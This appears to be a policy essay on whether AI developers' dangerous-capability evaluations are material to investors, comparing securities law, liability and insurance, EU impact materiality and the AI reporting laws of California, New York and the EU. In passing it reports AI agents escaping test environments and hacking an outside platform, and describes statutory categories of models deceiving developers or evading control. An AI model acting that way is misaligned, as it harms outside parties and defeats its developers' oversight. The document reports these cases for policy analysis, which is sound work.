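Suppose a share will be worth $110 in a year if humanity survives, and the money it costs today would grow to $104 in a bank. Both are worth nothing if everyone dies. With a 1% chance of extinction, the expected values are $108.90 for the share and $102.96 for the bank account. With a 20% chance, they are $88 and $83.20. The share is the better choice in both cases, because the risk reduces both values by the same proportion. An evaluation that raised the estimated chance from 1% to 20% would be terrible news for the investor, but it wouldn't change which investment to choose.

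Weil points out that nobody could sue afterwards either. In September, Anthropic and OpenAI still had to decide how to handle the problem in their offering documents. Semafor joked about it that month in *How do you price the end of the world?*, which includes a mock risk factor warning that the company cannot guarantee its products "will not precipitate the collapse of civilization".

Evidence of extinction risk could still be material indirectly, because a government that saw it might ban the model, and investors would want to sell before that happened. People who expected to die soon might also save less and spend more, but that would give them no reason to choose one company's shares over another's.

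Voting for more cautious directors might lower the risk, but Anthropic's outside shareholders probably couldn't achieve much this way. Mowshowitz expects the founders to control the company indefinitely through a special share.

### Making the company pay more

Allmendinger and colleagues want public authorities to make companies bear more of the cost of these harms, which in the formula means raising *s*.

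Weil's proposal is strict liability, under which a company pays for the harm even if it took reasonable care. Courts already apply this rule to abnormally dangerous activities, such as blasting with dynamite or keeping a tiger. For the $10 trillion disaster, raising *s* has these effects:

| Share the company must pay | Company's bill | Shareholders' expected loss | As a share of *V* |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
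| 0.1% | $10 billion | $1 million | 0.0001% |
| 1% | $100 billion | $10 million | 0.001% |
| 10% | $1 trillion | $100 million | 0.01% |
| 50% | $5 trillion | $100 million | 0.01% |
| 100% | $10 trillion | $100 million | 0.01% |

If the share of the harm the company is liable for rises from 1% to 10%, the shareholders' expected loss grows tenfold, but a further rise to 100% adds nothing to their loss because the company is already bankrupt at 10%. Legal scholars call this the judgment-proof problem. *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (2026) cites the economist Steven Shavell's explanation that people who can't fully pay for a harm will disregard any liability beyond what they own.

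Stronger liability works much better for harms that the company can survive. Suppose an evaluation reveals a 10% chance of a cyberattack that does $500 billion of damage. If the company would pay for 1% of the damage, shareholders expect to lose $500 million, or 0.05% of *V*. If it would pay for all the damage, they expect to lose $50 billion, or 5%, and the finding is probably material. However, Weil argues in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* that most of the expected harm from AI comes from catastrophes too large for anyone to compensate.

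In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) doubts that bankruptcy is the main thing weakening developers' incentives. Trout, who works for a company that insures AI, thinks competition for market share and overconfident founders matter at least as much. He also concludes that companies like Alphabet and Microsoft could almost certainly pay $20 billion in damages. That seems right, and $20 billion is only 2% of *V* in the example. But it is also only 0.2% of the $10 trillion harm, so we can infer little from his conclusion about the worst disasters.

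### Charging for the risk before the disaster

Weil responds to the cap by proposing that companies pay for near misses. If a model does modest harm in a way that suggests it could easily have caused a catastrophe, a court would add punitive damages for the larger risk.

Charging companies for near misses only works if near misses are common. Suppose there are 1,000 for every $10 trillion catastrophe. A court could charge $10 billion for each one, and over time the charges would add up to the cost of the catastrophe. A company worth $1 trillion could pay each charge, and its investors would have good reason to ask about evaluations suggesting that a near miss was more likely. If there are only ten near misses per catastrophe, each charge would have to be $1 trillion, and the first would bankrupt the company.

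*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024) objects that no court has used punitive damages in this way and that doing so might violate the constitutional right to due process. It may also be hard to identify which small harms are signs of a larger danger, in which case a company would learn little from being charged for them.

A government could instead charge the developer directly for the risk. Trout suggests that the state could insure against disasters that no commercial insurer can cover, and set premiums according to the danger. For extinction, the premium would amount to a tax, since no government could pay out afterwards.

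If the 1 in 10,000 chance of a $10 trillion disaster applied every year, a premium equal to the public's expected loss would be $1 billion a year. If an evaluation raised the estimated chance to 1 in 1,000, the premium would rise to $10 billion. That is more than the annual profit of about $7 billion that Anthropic's third-quarter results imply, so the evaluation would almost certainly be material.

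The cap at *V* matters much less here, because the company pays while it is still in business. A large fine for releasing a model without adequate safeguards would work similarly. But the government could set the premium only if developers had already reported their evaluations to it.

### Compulsory insurance

Lawmakers could also require developers to buy commercial insurance. Harvard College (2026) announced a February talk in which Weil was to propose insurance requirements that increase with a model's dangerous capabilities. Under such a rule, an evaluation that found dangerous capabilities could raise a company's insurance costs even if the model had caused no harm.

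Anthropic warned investors that even the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident, Nolan reports. It also said that its existing policies "may not provide sufficient coverage" (Zeballos-Roig, 2026, *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*).

Other evidence supports the warning. Trout estimates that a company can buy at most about $20 billion of commercial insurance, even by combining policies. The US property and casualty insurance industry had a total surplus (the money it holds beyond what it owes) of about $1.1 trillion, roughly a ninth of the harm in the example.

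AI developers seem to have much less insurance cover than Trout's limit. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a report from the Washington think tank CSIS, says OpenAI could reportedly get only about $300 million. Specialist AI policies stop at $25–50 million. Anthropic agreed to pay a $1.5 billion copyright settlement out of its own funds, and copyright disputes are a fairly ordinary risk compared with those from dangerous capabilities.

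Suppose a law required the full $20 billion of coverage anyway. That would pay for 0.2% of a $10 trillion disaster. If the disaster had a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening, the insurer's expected payout for it would be $2 million. The real premium would be higher, because the insurer would want a profit and the policy would also cover smaller, more likely incidents. But the part of the premium that reflected the disaster would be far too small for investors to notice.

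CSIS gives two reasons for insurers' reluctance. A failure in one widely used model could cause losses at thousands of customers at once, so an insurer can't count on some of them avoiding losses. Insurers also can't see how companies use AI or whether their safety controls exist. Evaluation results might help with the second problem, and a developer could show them to an insurer in confidence without telling its investors or the public.

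Compulsory insurance could matter more as a condition of doing business than as an expense. If a developer could not legally sell a model without cover, and its insurer withdrew after seeing an alarming evaluation, sales would stop. The evaluation would then be material even if the premium had been small. Insurers seem willing to refuse cover for AI. CSIS cites a news report that state regulators had approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI from corporate policies.

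The usual model for insuring catastrophes is nuclear power, where the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 caps what plant operators have to pay. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout 2024) recommends a version for frontier AI, with strict but limited liability and compulsory insurance. CSIS wants Congress to prepare a federal backstop for losses that private insurers can't absorb. Weil objects that a cap makes sense for compensating victims but not for preventing catastrophes.

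A liability cap would also make the investor test less sensitive to the worst dangers. If the law capped the company's liability at $50 billion, shareholders' expected loss from the $10 trillion disaster would be $5 million, half what it would be if the company paid 1% of the harm. A federal backstop would make victims more likely to receive some money, but taxpayers would provide much of it, and the evaluation would be even less likely to be material.

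## Disclosure based on effects on people

A harm that never costs the company anything can't be material under the investor test. European law also uses impact materiality, which judges a matter's importance by the company's effect on people and the environment. Double materiality combines this with financial materiality, so a company must report anything that is material in either sense.

### How the European standards assess harm

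Under a 2022 EU law, the Corporate Sustainability Reporting Directive, large companies publish a sustainability statement every year, following detailed standards drafted by EFRAG, a nonprofit that advises the European Commission. The current text, EFRAG's *2026 Revised ESRS* (2026), requires a company to report on a topic if it relates to the company's material "actual or potential, positive or negative impacts on people or the environment", including impacts connected with its products. An impact can be material even if it has no financial effect.

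The company judges how severe a negative impact is by considering three factors:

- **Scale:** how serious the harm is.
- **Scope:** how widespread it is, which for people can mean how many it affects.
- **Irremediable character:** how far anyone could restore the people or the environment to their previous state.

Any one of these can make an impact severe. For a harm that has already happened, materiality depends only on severity. For a harm that might happen, the company combines severity with likelihood, but severity takes precedence if the harm would be to human rights. The standards set no formula for combining the two, and a company doesn't have to use numbers. It can't offset harms against benefits.

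### The EU's cutbacks

The EU has been shrinking this system since February 2025, when the Commission proposed a package of amendments called Omnibus I. The package took effect in March 2026, and member states have until March 19, 2027 to write the reporting changes into national law (Latham & Watkins, *EU Sustainability Omnibus Published in the Official Journal*, 2026). The reporting law now covers only companies with more than 1,000 employees and €450 million in annual turnover (INC, *EU*, 2026). EY (2026) says this removed more than 80% of the companies previously covered.

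EFRAG's draft standards also cut mandatory datapoints (individual items a company has to report) by 61%, according to the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... amending Delegated Regulation (EU) 2023/2772* (2026). The Commission adopted the final version in July 2026, and companies must use it from their 2027 financial year. The final version keeps impact materiality but generally forbids companies from including immaterial information, whereas EFRAG's draft only let them leave it out.

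American developers would come under a separate standard, still in draft. EFRAG's *ESRS for Certain Non-EU Undertakings in Accordance with Article 40a* (2026) explains that it would apply to companies with EU turnover above €450 million in each of two consecutive years and an EU branch or subsidiary with turnover above €200 million. The first reports, covering 2028, are due in 2029. A US stock market listing makes no difference, so OpenAI could have to report even if it stays private.

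EFRAG's draft standard for non-EU companies covers only impacts, not financial risks, according to ESG Today's *EFRAG Releases Proposed CSRD Sustainability Reporting Standards for Non-EU Companies*. The article also reports that about 1,200 companies would have to comply, down from roughly 10,000 under the earlier rules. At the Commission's request, EFRAG included an option that would let some companies limit their non-climate disclosures to impacts related to the EU, though its board has reservations about the option. The option might not matter much for biological weapons, since an engineered virus could easily reach Europe.

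### One finding under both tests

Suppose the invented AI company discovered in November that its flagship model could help a novice make a pathogen, and finished the safeguards by the end of December, in time for the January launch. The discovery would probably be immaterial to investors. Suppose the company also had to apply the full European standards to the year ending that December.

The company would start by identifying the possible harm, an epidemic that someone starts with the model's help. It might object that a criminal would be responsible for the epidemic. But the standards include harms that are only indirectly connected to a company. One of their examples is a manufacturer that uses cobalt from a mine that employs children, several suppliers away. Harm that someone causes with help from the company's own product seems at least as closely connected.

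Severity is the easy part. An epidemic could kill people in many countries, and nobody can undo a death.

Likelihood is much harder to judge. Suppose experts estimate that the model adds a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of an epidemic that kills 100,000 people, and that safeguards reduce this chance to 1 in 10,000. The company may count safeguards only if they are already in place and it can reasonably assume that they work. It finished them before the end of the year, so it can use the lower estimate. The expected toll is then ten deaths a year, compared with 100 if the safeguards had been unfinished at year-end.

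The finding is probably material, although the standards don't specify how many expected deaths are enough. The company would probably have to treat a threat to so many lives as a potential human rights impact, so it couldn't dismiss the danger just because an epidemic was unlikely. Even a danger the company controls well may need reporting, because readers may want to know how it is controlled.

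| | Investor test | Impact materiality |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Whose losses count | Shareholders' | Everyone's |
| Effect of working safeguards | They prevent the delay, leaving a small cost | They make the harm less likely but no less severe |
| Effect of the company's size | The same loss matters less at a larger company | None |
| Result for this finding | Probably immaterial | Probably material |

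None of the ten topics in the European standards specifically addresses AI, as Allmendinger and colleagues note, so the company would have to write its own disclosure. The disclosure would cover who oversees the danger, what the company is doing about it, and any useful measurements, but it might not include the virology scores. The company could also omit trade secrets, classified information and some security-related information if it said it was using an exemption. The disclosure might end up little more detailed than the statement in Anthropic's prospectus that its models "have demonstrated" dangerous capabilities.

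The disclosure would also come late, because sustainability statements are part of the annual report. The public would probably read about the November finding in the spring, after the model had been on sale for months.

The investor test can also cover events that a test based on effects on people would miss. A three-month delay that costs $3 billion is almost certainly material to investors, but the delay itself may hurt nobody else. A system based only on impact materiality, like the EU's draft for foreign companies, could leave it out.

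### Lipton's case for informing everyone else

Ann Lipton, an American law professor, wants the US to follow the EU's example. In *Corporate Reporting*, Lipton (2022) argues that regulators, customers and employees can't punish corporate behavior they don't know about. The usual defense of companies that pursue only profit relies on such punishment. It holds that bad behavior stops being profitable because regulators fine companies that break the law, customers avoid harmful products, and employees leave for better employers. US law gives investors the information they need to push companies toward profit, but it gives everyone else much less information to use in pushing back.

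Requiring companies to inform the public directly would help with secret dangers, where the argument that harm to people eventually costs the company money is weakest. People could then learn about a danger before it became expensive for the company.

Lipton (2018), in *Mixed Company*, describes how people who want social information have to justify their requests in financial terms. A trust that pays for union members' health care asked drug companies to explain the high prices of specialty drugs. It argued that the prices might anger the public and lead to new laws, which would hurt shareholders. Lipton finds it far more plausible that the trust wanted lower prices because it had to pay for the drugs. A group worried about engineered pandemics is in a similar position if it has to justify a request for evaluation results by arguing that lawsuits might hurt the share price. The company can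 answer that the lawsuits would cost little, without addressing the risk of a pandemic.

Lipton also points out that investors who choose shares for ethical reasons get little protection. If a company lies to them about its social conduct, they can recover damages only for money they lost because of the lie.

Under Lipton's proposal, all large companies, public or private, would report on subjects such as their environmental impact, treatment of workers, political activity and customer protection, including safety. Dangerous AI capabilities aren't on the list, which dates from December 2022. They might fit under customer safety, although most victims of an epidemic would not be customers.

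Lipton's *Not Everything is About Investors* (2019) found that proposals for general corporate disclosure were common in the early twentieth century and again in the 1970s. Each time, lawmakers directed the information to investors instead, expecting them to act as a proxy for society. Lipton thinks this compromise no longer works, partly because companies can now grow very large without having to file public reports.

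Historical evidence gives less support to the idea that such disclosure would work. Three federal bodies tried to use publicity against corporate excesses in the early 1900s and largely failed, according to research summarized by Ivey Business School.

### Public benefit corporations and the Public Risk Statement

Anthropic already has to report on its effects on people because it is a public benefit corporation. Delaware law requires such a company to give its stockholders a statement at least every two years on how it has promoted its stated public benefit and the interests of people materially affected by its conduct. The statement must include the board's objectives, its standards for measuring progress, factual information based on those standards, and an assessment of how well the company has done.

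A dangerous-capability finding might never appear in this statement, since the board chooses what to measure. The company also isn't legally required to publish the statement or have anyone outside check it, unless its charter or bylaws say so. Anthropic publishes a public benefit report anyway.

The public has little power to enforce any of this. Only stockholders can sue over how directors balance profit against other interests, and they must own at least 2% of the shares or, at a listed company, shares worth $2 million if that is less. Someone who fell ill in an epidemic would have no claim under these provisions.

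Chakravorti complains that Anthropic's disclosures as a public benefit corporation describe effort rather than results. In October 2026 he proposed that the company file a second document, a "Public Risk Statement", on how its products could harm everyone else. It could include harms from his register of AI risks that the prospectus omits. His examples include a person in the Netherlands wrongly flagged for fraud by an algorithm, and a Kenyan worker with the traumatic job of labeling toxic content. The statement would also explain who checks the AI's work, and whether they have the time, records and authority to overrule it.

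The public would learn much more about everyday harms from this than from the prospectus, but perhaps not more about dangerous capabilities. The register draws on investigations, court cases, and media and technical reports, and emphasizes harms that people have already suffered, so it could easily omit a laboratory result about a model that nobody has misused. The proposal would also need a law to compel disclosure if Anthropic declined.

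Chakravorti adds that these costs will matter to future investors. That argument might help persuade Anthropic, but Lipton wants to make this kind of financial justification unnecessary.

### What happened when mines reported to investors

The best evidence that disclosure in securities filings can protect people other than investors comes from the mine-safety reports that Congress required in a 2010 law after the Massey explosion. The SEC's *Mine Safety Disclosure* (2011) requires companies to list certain violations, orders, legal actions and deaths in their periodic reports, and to file an 8-K when they receive certain orders from the federal mine safety agency, including imminent-danger orders.

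The agency already published these records on its website, so any effect of the rule had to come from putting the information in financial reports, not from revealing it for the first time. *The real effects of mandated information on social responsibility in financial reports* (Christensen, Floyd and colleagues, 2017) compares mines whose owners file with the SEC to mines whose owners don't. The study covered 151 SEC-registered owners, according to Woody's *Academics Assess Benefits of Disclosure as Tool for Social Change*.

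Citations per inspection hour fell by about 11% at the affected mines relative to the others, and injuries fell by 13%. But Chicago Booth's *Is Dodd-Frank an Instrument of Social Change?* reports that productivity also fell, by 0.9% relative to mines outside the rule.

The comparison helps answer the objection that mines became safer because inspectors became stricter, since inspectors visited both groups. It is less able to rule out other differences between the groups. For example, large listed companies might have feared becoming the next Massey and improved safety even without the rule.

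Investors also reacted to information that was already public. When a safety citation appeared in an 8-K as well as on the agency's website, the median share price reaction was 1.4 percentage points worse than when it appeared only on the website. After imminent danger orders, mutual funds' ownership of the companies fell more than twice as much if there was an 8-K. Many investors apparently hadn't noticed these facts on the website, though a lawyer might have argued that they were already part of the total mix. So requiring a developer to repeat results from its system cards in SEC filings could affect its behavior.

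An important weakness of the analogy is that AI developers mostly choose their own tests and thresholds, so they could respond to a disclosure rule by running fewer or easier tests. A mining company can't improve its record by looking for fewer problems, because government inspectors issue the citations. Allmendinger and colleagues cite a case in which AI providers reduced differences in their systems' error rates after an audit made those differences public, but that audit was independent, as mine inspections are.

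### Conflict minerals and compelled speech

The same 2010 law contained a less successful disclosure requirement. Armed groups in the Democratic Republic of the Congo were making money from mines, so Congress required companies that use tin, tantalum, tungsten or gold in their products to investigate whether the metals came from that region and report to the SEC. Many companies reported that they couldn't tell. In 2024 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, found that peace and security in the Congo had not improved under the rule.

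One likely reason for the difference is that a mining company can make its own mine safer, whereas a phone manufacturer may be many suppliers away from an armed group. AI developers are more like the mining companies because they control their models' training, safeguards and release.

Business groups challenged the conflict-minerals rule in *National Association of Manufacturers v. SEC*. In 2014, the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., upheld most of the rule but struck down the requirement that some companies describe their products as not "DRC conflict free", because the First Amendment limits the government's power to compel speech. It reaffirmed that decision in 2015. Courts are more lenient when the government requires purely factual and uncontroversial statements in advertising, but the majority held that this leniency didn't apply to the SEC reports. It also thought the label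 carried a moral judgment, and objected to making a company "confess blood on its hands".

The challengers did not make the same objection to reporting facts about supply chains. So a law that required a developer to call its model "unsafe" would be easier to attack than one that required it to report a score of 0.87 on a virology test. A requirement to report that a model had crossed the company's own threshold would fall in between, because it involves judgment but the company would be repeating a conclusion it had already reached, in terms it had chosen.

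Developers in California could also cite *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024). The Ninth Circuit held in that case that the state probably could not constitutionally require social media companies to report how they defined and dealt with hate speech, disinformation and similar content. A developer might argue that its views on catastrophic risk are just as contested.

Being as open as Lipton is about the purpose of disclosure could be a legal disadvantage. Courts seldom object to the extensive disclosure that securities law requires when the aim is to protect investors. The SEC had acknowledged that the conflict-minerals rule was mainly meant to achieve social benefits, which made it harder to defend as ordinary securities regulation. A rule openly based on impact materiality would have the same problem.

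### Where disclosure would stop, and who could use it

Critics of impact materiality worry that it has no clear limit, because almost everything a large company does affects somebody. The EU's experience gives them some support, since it first required so much that it later cut most of the datapoints and exempted most of the companies. But an AI rule could be much narrower. Congress gave mining companies a list of events to report and did not ask them to assess all their effects on society. A similar list for frontier developers might include crossing a threshold for biological weapons, or a model escaping its test environment. However, a list can miss dangers nobody anticipated, which a general test might catch.

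The SEC's lack of expertise is a stronger objection to putting it in charge. Lipton agrees that the agency has no special expertise in social disclosure, and suggests that the US may need a separate regulator for it. The mining rule avoided the problem because mine inspectors decided what counted as a violation, and the SEC only had to make sure companies reported it. The same division could work for AI if a competent public body tested the models or reviewed developers' tests.

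Allmendinger and colleagues argue that accountability depends on whether the people who receive information can impose consequences. If they can't, even accurate disclosure may achieve little. After its 2023 robotaxi accident, Cruise recalled the software in all 950 of its vehicles. Meta shut down Facebook's face recognition system eight months after a court approved a $650 million privacy settlement. Allmendinger and colleagues attribute changes like these to pressure from regulators, courts or the press rather than to disclosure itself.

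Readers of an AI developer's impact report would differ a lot in how much they could influence the developer. Investors could sell their shares, as the mutual funds did, but Anthropic's outside shareholders probably couldn't outvote its founders. Business customers could switch to a rival, though they might not want to give up a better model to reduce a risk that falls mostly on other people. People who would suffer in an epidemic but don't buy the product couldn't boycott it. The developer's own researchers may have the most influence because they are hard to replace, but many of them would know about the finding before the company reported it.

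## What AI regulators require, and what triggers a report

Several laws require developers to report some evaluation results, whether or not investors would care about them. California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026, New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and the EU's AI Act covers the most advanced models sold in Europe. All three base their requirements on harm to the public, but they differ on which findings a developer must report, how quickly, and to whom.

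### How the state laws define severe harm

Both state laws are built around "catastrophic risk", and they define it in the same way. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the Californian statute, describes it as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to one of two outcomes in a single incident: death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also do one of the following:

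- give expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight
- evade the control of its developer or user

Both laws also exclude a fall in share value from property damage, although the investor test does count such losses. Without this exclusion, a developer whose market value dropped by $1 billion after an incident might have had to treat its shareholders' losses as a catastrophe.

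The definition still leaves out a lot. If criminals directed a model to break into hospitals, the attack would have human oversight, so it probably wouldn't qualify however much damage it did. A model acting alone could steal $2 billion through 10,000 thefts of $200,000 each, but a court might not call that a single incident.

The laws also apply only to models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. As training methods improve, a dangerous model could easily require less computing than that. California's Department of Technology must recommend each year, starting by January 1, 2027, whether to update the definitions of covered models and developers.

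### Which findings reach the state

Most of the duties in SB 53 fall on "large" developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. When a large developer releases a new model, it must publish a transparency report, which can be a system card. The report must summarize the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and the extent to which outside evaluators were involved.

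The company must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of its models, normally every three months. The summaries are confidential, although an earlier version of the bill would have made the assessments public, according to an analysis published by the California Legislature.

A developer must also report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. There are four kinds: someone steals a model's weights, or accesses or alters them without authorization, and this causes death or injury; a catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm; the developer loses control of a model and this causes death or injury; or a model deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.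 Deception doesn't count if it happens in an evaluation designed to elicit it.

A dangerous-capability result is not, by itself, any of these. If a laboratory finds that a model can help make a pathogen, the finding itself has harmed nobody, so the state learns of it only through a launch report or a quarterly summary. According to a California State Assembly analysis, lawmakers narrowed some types of incident to those that cause actual harm.

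Suppose a company sends its quarterly summary on January 5, and on January 10 its biologists find that an internal model can guide a novice through making a pathogen. The state might not learn of this finding until April, or might never learn of it if the company shelves the model and nobody uses it.

New York's law follows California's closely but is stricter about incidents. *An Act to amend the general business law* (New York State Senate, 2026) gives a developer 72 hours to report an incident, starting when the developer knows enough to reasonably believe one has occurred. A company therefore can't delay the deadline by putting off a formal decision. The reports go to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, which can also write rules requiring more information. It could presumably require a prompt report whenever a model crosses a threshold for biological weapons.

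DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) warns that both state laws could be prime targets for the Trump administration, which wants federal agencies to challenge state AI laws it considers too burdensome.

### The EU's Model Reports

The AI Act applies special duties to general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The term covers large-scale harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole, with no minimum number of deaths. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, a tenth of the American threshold.

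The AI Office's *Code of Practice* (2025) describes one way for developers to comply. The code is voluntary, but OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed it. The Future of Life Institute's copy of the relevant part, *Safety & Security Chapter*, includes a statement from the lead drafters, who had assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have these duties.

A signatory must normally give the AI Office, part of the European Commission, a "Model Report" by the time it puts a model on the market. The report contains all evaluation results relevant to systemic risk, explains how the company ran and scored each test, and includes at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs. It also compares the risk when safeguards are in place with the risk when testers draw out the model's full capabilities. Bowen and colleagues asked companies to publish similar information, but the detailed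 report goes to a regulator and the public gets a summary at most.

The company has to update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its case for the model's safety "has been materially undermined". For its most capable models, it must also send an update at least every six months, with some exceptions.

Incidents have separate deadlines. A signatory has two days to report serious and irreversible disruption to critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, property or the environment. It must report even if it only suspects that its model was responsible, as long as that is reasonably likely.

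These rules could impose very different reporting duties for the same event. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped their test environments and hacked an outside platform. The code's five-day deadline would have applied if the models involved fell under the Act. California might have received no incident report, because nobody was injured and the damage was presumably far below $1 billion. The main exception would be if the agents had deceived OpenAI to get around its controls.

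| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU AI Act and code |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Severe harm | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from one incident | Same as California | Large-scale harm to health, safety, security, rights or society |
| When evaluation results are due | At release | At release | At release, then when the safety case is materially undermined, and usually every six months |
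| Incident deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Recipient | Public for launch reports; Office of Emergency Services for incidents | Public for launch reports; Department of Financial Services for incidents | AI Office, and national authorities for some incidents; summary for the public where needed |
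| Internally used models | Confidential summary, normally every three months | Same, on any other schedule the office agrees to | Disputed, because the Act exempts models used for research before release |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

For the invented AI company with $40 billion in annual revenue, the maximum penalty for one violation of California's SB 53 is $1 million, or 0.0025% of revenue. The EU maximum is $1.2 billion, or 3%. A serious breach of the EU rules could therefore be material to investors because of the fine alone, whereas a breach of SB 53 would matter to them mainly if it damaged the company's reputation or led to other lawsuits.

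In all three systems, the developer largely decides what its tests measure and where to set its thresholds. California can penalize a company for breaking its own safety framework, but Stelling and colleagues note that it is legally unclear what would count as a violation. For example, if a company promises only to pause development "as appropriate", a court would struggle to say when it should have paused.

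### What "material" means in these laws

The word "material" appears throughout the state laws, but its meaning varies. In the definition of catastrophic risk, a "material risk" seems to mean one that is more than negligible, and a model "materially contributes" to harm if it plays a real part in causing it. Neither meaning depends on what investors think.

The most important use of the term "material" is in SB 53, which forbids frontier developers from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage it. The law does not specify to whom the statement must be material.

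The reasonable-investor test from securities law would fit badly with a statute that excludes shareholders' losses from its definition of damage. The legislature also didn't mention investors when it said that reporting should "provide the government and the public with timely and accurate information". A court could still adopt the test, since judges know it well.

Alternatively, a court could ask whether the statement would matter to customers. This would be a fairly natural step, because SB 53 is in the same code as California's laws on unfair competition and false advertising. But most victims of an epidemic would never have bought the product. The best reading is probably that a statement is material if it would matter to someone trying to judge or reduce the danger to the public, such as an official, an independent researcher or a hospital planning for emergencies.

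The outcome of a case could depend on whether a misstatement is judged by its importance to investors or to safety officials. Suppose a developer treats virology scores above 0.80 as notable. Its model scores 0.81, but the developer reports 0.79. No investor would pay a different price for the shares because of such a small error, but a safety official would wrongly conclude that the model had stayed below the company's own level of concern.

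SB 53 excuses false or misleading statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable under the circumstances. This is a little stricter than securities law, which often protects a sincere opinion even if it was unreasonable. SB 53's ban on such statements applies to all frontier developers, but the $1 million penalty applies only to large ones.

A commenter on the post *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* worried that companies would avoid violating the law's ban on false statements by no longer talking about catastrophic risk. Investor lawsuits create the same incentive, but it is weaker under SB 53 because a large developer cannot release a new model without summarizing its risk assessments. The ban might still discourage voluntary disclosure, such as interviews, blog posts and the more candid passages of system cards.

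The European code uses "materially" in a more promising way. A company must update its Model Report when new facts materially undermine its argument that the model's risks are acceptable. This resembles the total mix test in *TSC*, which also compares a new fact with what people already know. But under the code, the new fact has to change the case for the model's safety, regardless of its effect on the value of the shares.

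Suppose a company justified a release by saying that its safeguards fail in no more than 2% of attempts to get around them, and a new test finds that they fail in 10%. The company would have to update its report even if sales were unaffected. A vague justification is much harder to undermine, so a company could try to avoid updates by never giving a number. The code partly deals with this by making companies list in advance the foreseeable conditions under which their justification would no longer hold.

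### False statements to the government

Federal law has a separate materiality test for false statements to the government. Section 1001 of the federal criminal code makes it a crime to knowingly and willfully make a materially false statement in a matter within the federal government's jurisdiction, normally punishable by up to five years in prison.

The usual definition comes from *Kungys v. United States*, which the Supreme Court decided in 1988, two months after *Basic*. Juozas Kungys had given a false date and place of birth when he applied for US citizenship. The Court held that a false statement is material if it has a natural tendency to influence the agency's decision, or is capable of influencing it, even if the agency didn't believe the statement. The government had not shown that Kungys's false statements met even this standard.

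Cruise's 2023 robotaxi accident shows how this works for an AI safety incident. The company's crash report to the federal road safety agency did not mention that the car had dragged a pedestrian. In November 2024, Cruise admitted to providing a false record to influence a federal investigation and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine. An agency deciding whether to investigate or order a recall would want to know about the dragging, regardless of how the omission affected the share price.

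The agency test is easier to satisfy than the investor test. A statement only has to be capable of influencing a decision, which is close to the "might" standard that the Supreme Court rejected in *TSC*. A low threshold does little harm when the law punishes only deliberate lies, because honest companies don't risk liability. It would work much less well as a reporting rule, because nearly every evaluation result could influence some official's decision and developers would have to report almost everything.

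The test also depends on what the agency can decide. The European Commission can restrict a model's access to the market, so many test results could affect its decisions. California's Office of Emergency Services can't stop a release under SB 53. It can review incident reports and pass them to lawmakers or other agencies, so a lie could still influence it, but a defendant could more easily argue that there was no decision to influence. Section 1001 would not normally apply to a report sent only to a state agency, so California would have to rely on SB 53 or its other laws.

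### What an investor trigger would send to a safety regulator

One possible rule would require developers to report to safety regulators whatever is material to investors. Listed companies already have lawyers and committees who decide what is material, so the rule would be cheap to adopt. Regulators would also learn of the many serious safety problems that cost money.

But if the safeguards are ready in time for the January launch, the hypothetical AI company's pathogen finding is probably immaterial, so under an investor trigger the regulator would not learn of it. The regulator could use the result to check whether the safeguards work, ask whether rival developers have found the same thing, and warn the companies that sell synthetic DNA.

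Now suppose the launch is delayed from January to April because a supplier delivers computer chips late. The company loses $3 billion in sales, or 7.5% of revenue, and the delay is almost certainly material. The company would have to report the delay to the safety regulator, which could do nothing useful with the information. It would also have to report a large copyright settlement, a price war or the loss of a major customer. An agency with a small staff could easily miss a safety report among these.

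| | Pathogen finding, launch on time | Late chips, launch delayed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cost to the company | $260 million | $3 billion |
| Danger to the public | Possibly severe | None |
| Investor trigger | Probably no report | Report |
| SB 53 | Summary published at launch | No report |
| EU code | Full results to the AI Office by launch | No report |

Materiality depends on a company's size, so an investor trigger could also require a report from a company that sells only AI but not from a conglomerate with the same model and the same finding. Large companies run some of the most capable models, so the regulator would know least about developers it has good reason to watch.

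A regulator could ignore reports that have nothing to do with safety, but it couldn't correct for missing safety reports, because it wouldn't know what was missing.

### An older model: reporting dangerous chemicals

Section 8(e) of the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 requires a company that makes, processes or distributes a chemical to tell the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) immediately if it obtains information, including test results, that reasonably supports the conclusion that the chemical presents a substantial risk of injury to health or the environment. The EPA's guidance generally allows 30 days to report, but only 24 hours for emergencies.

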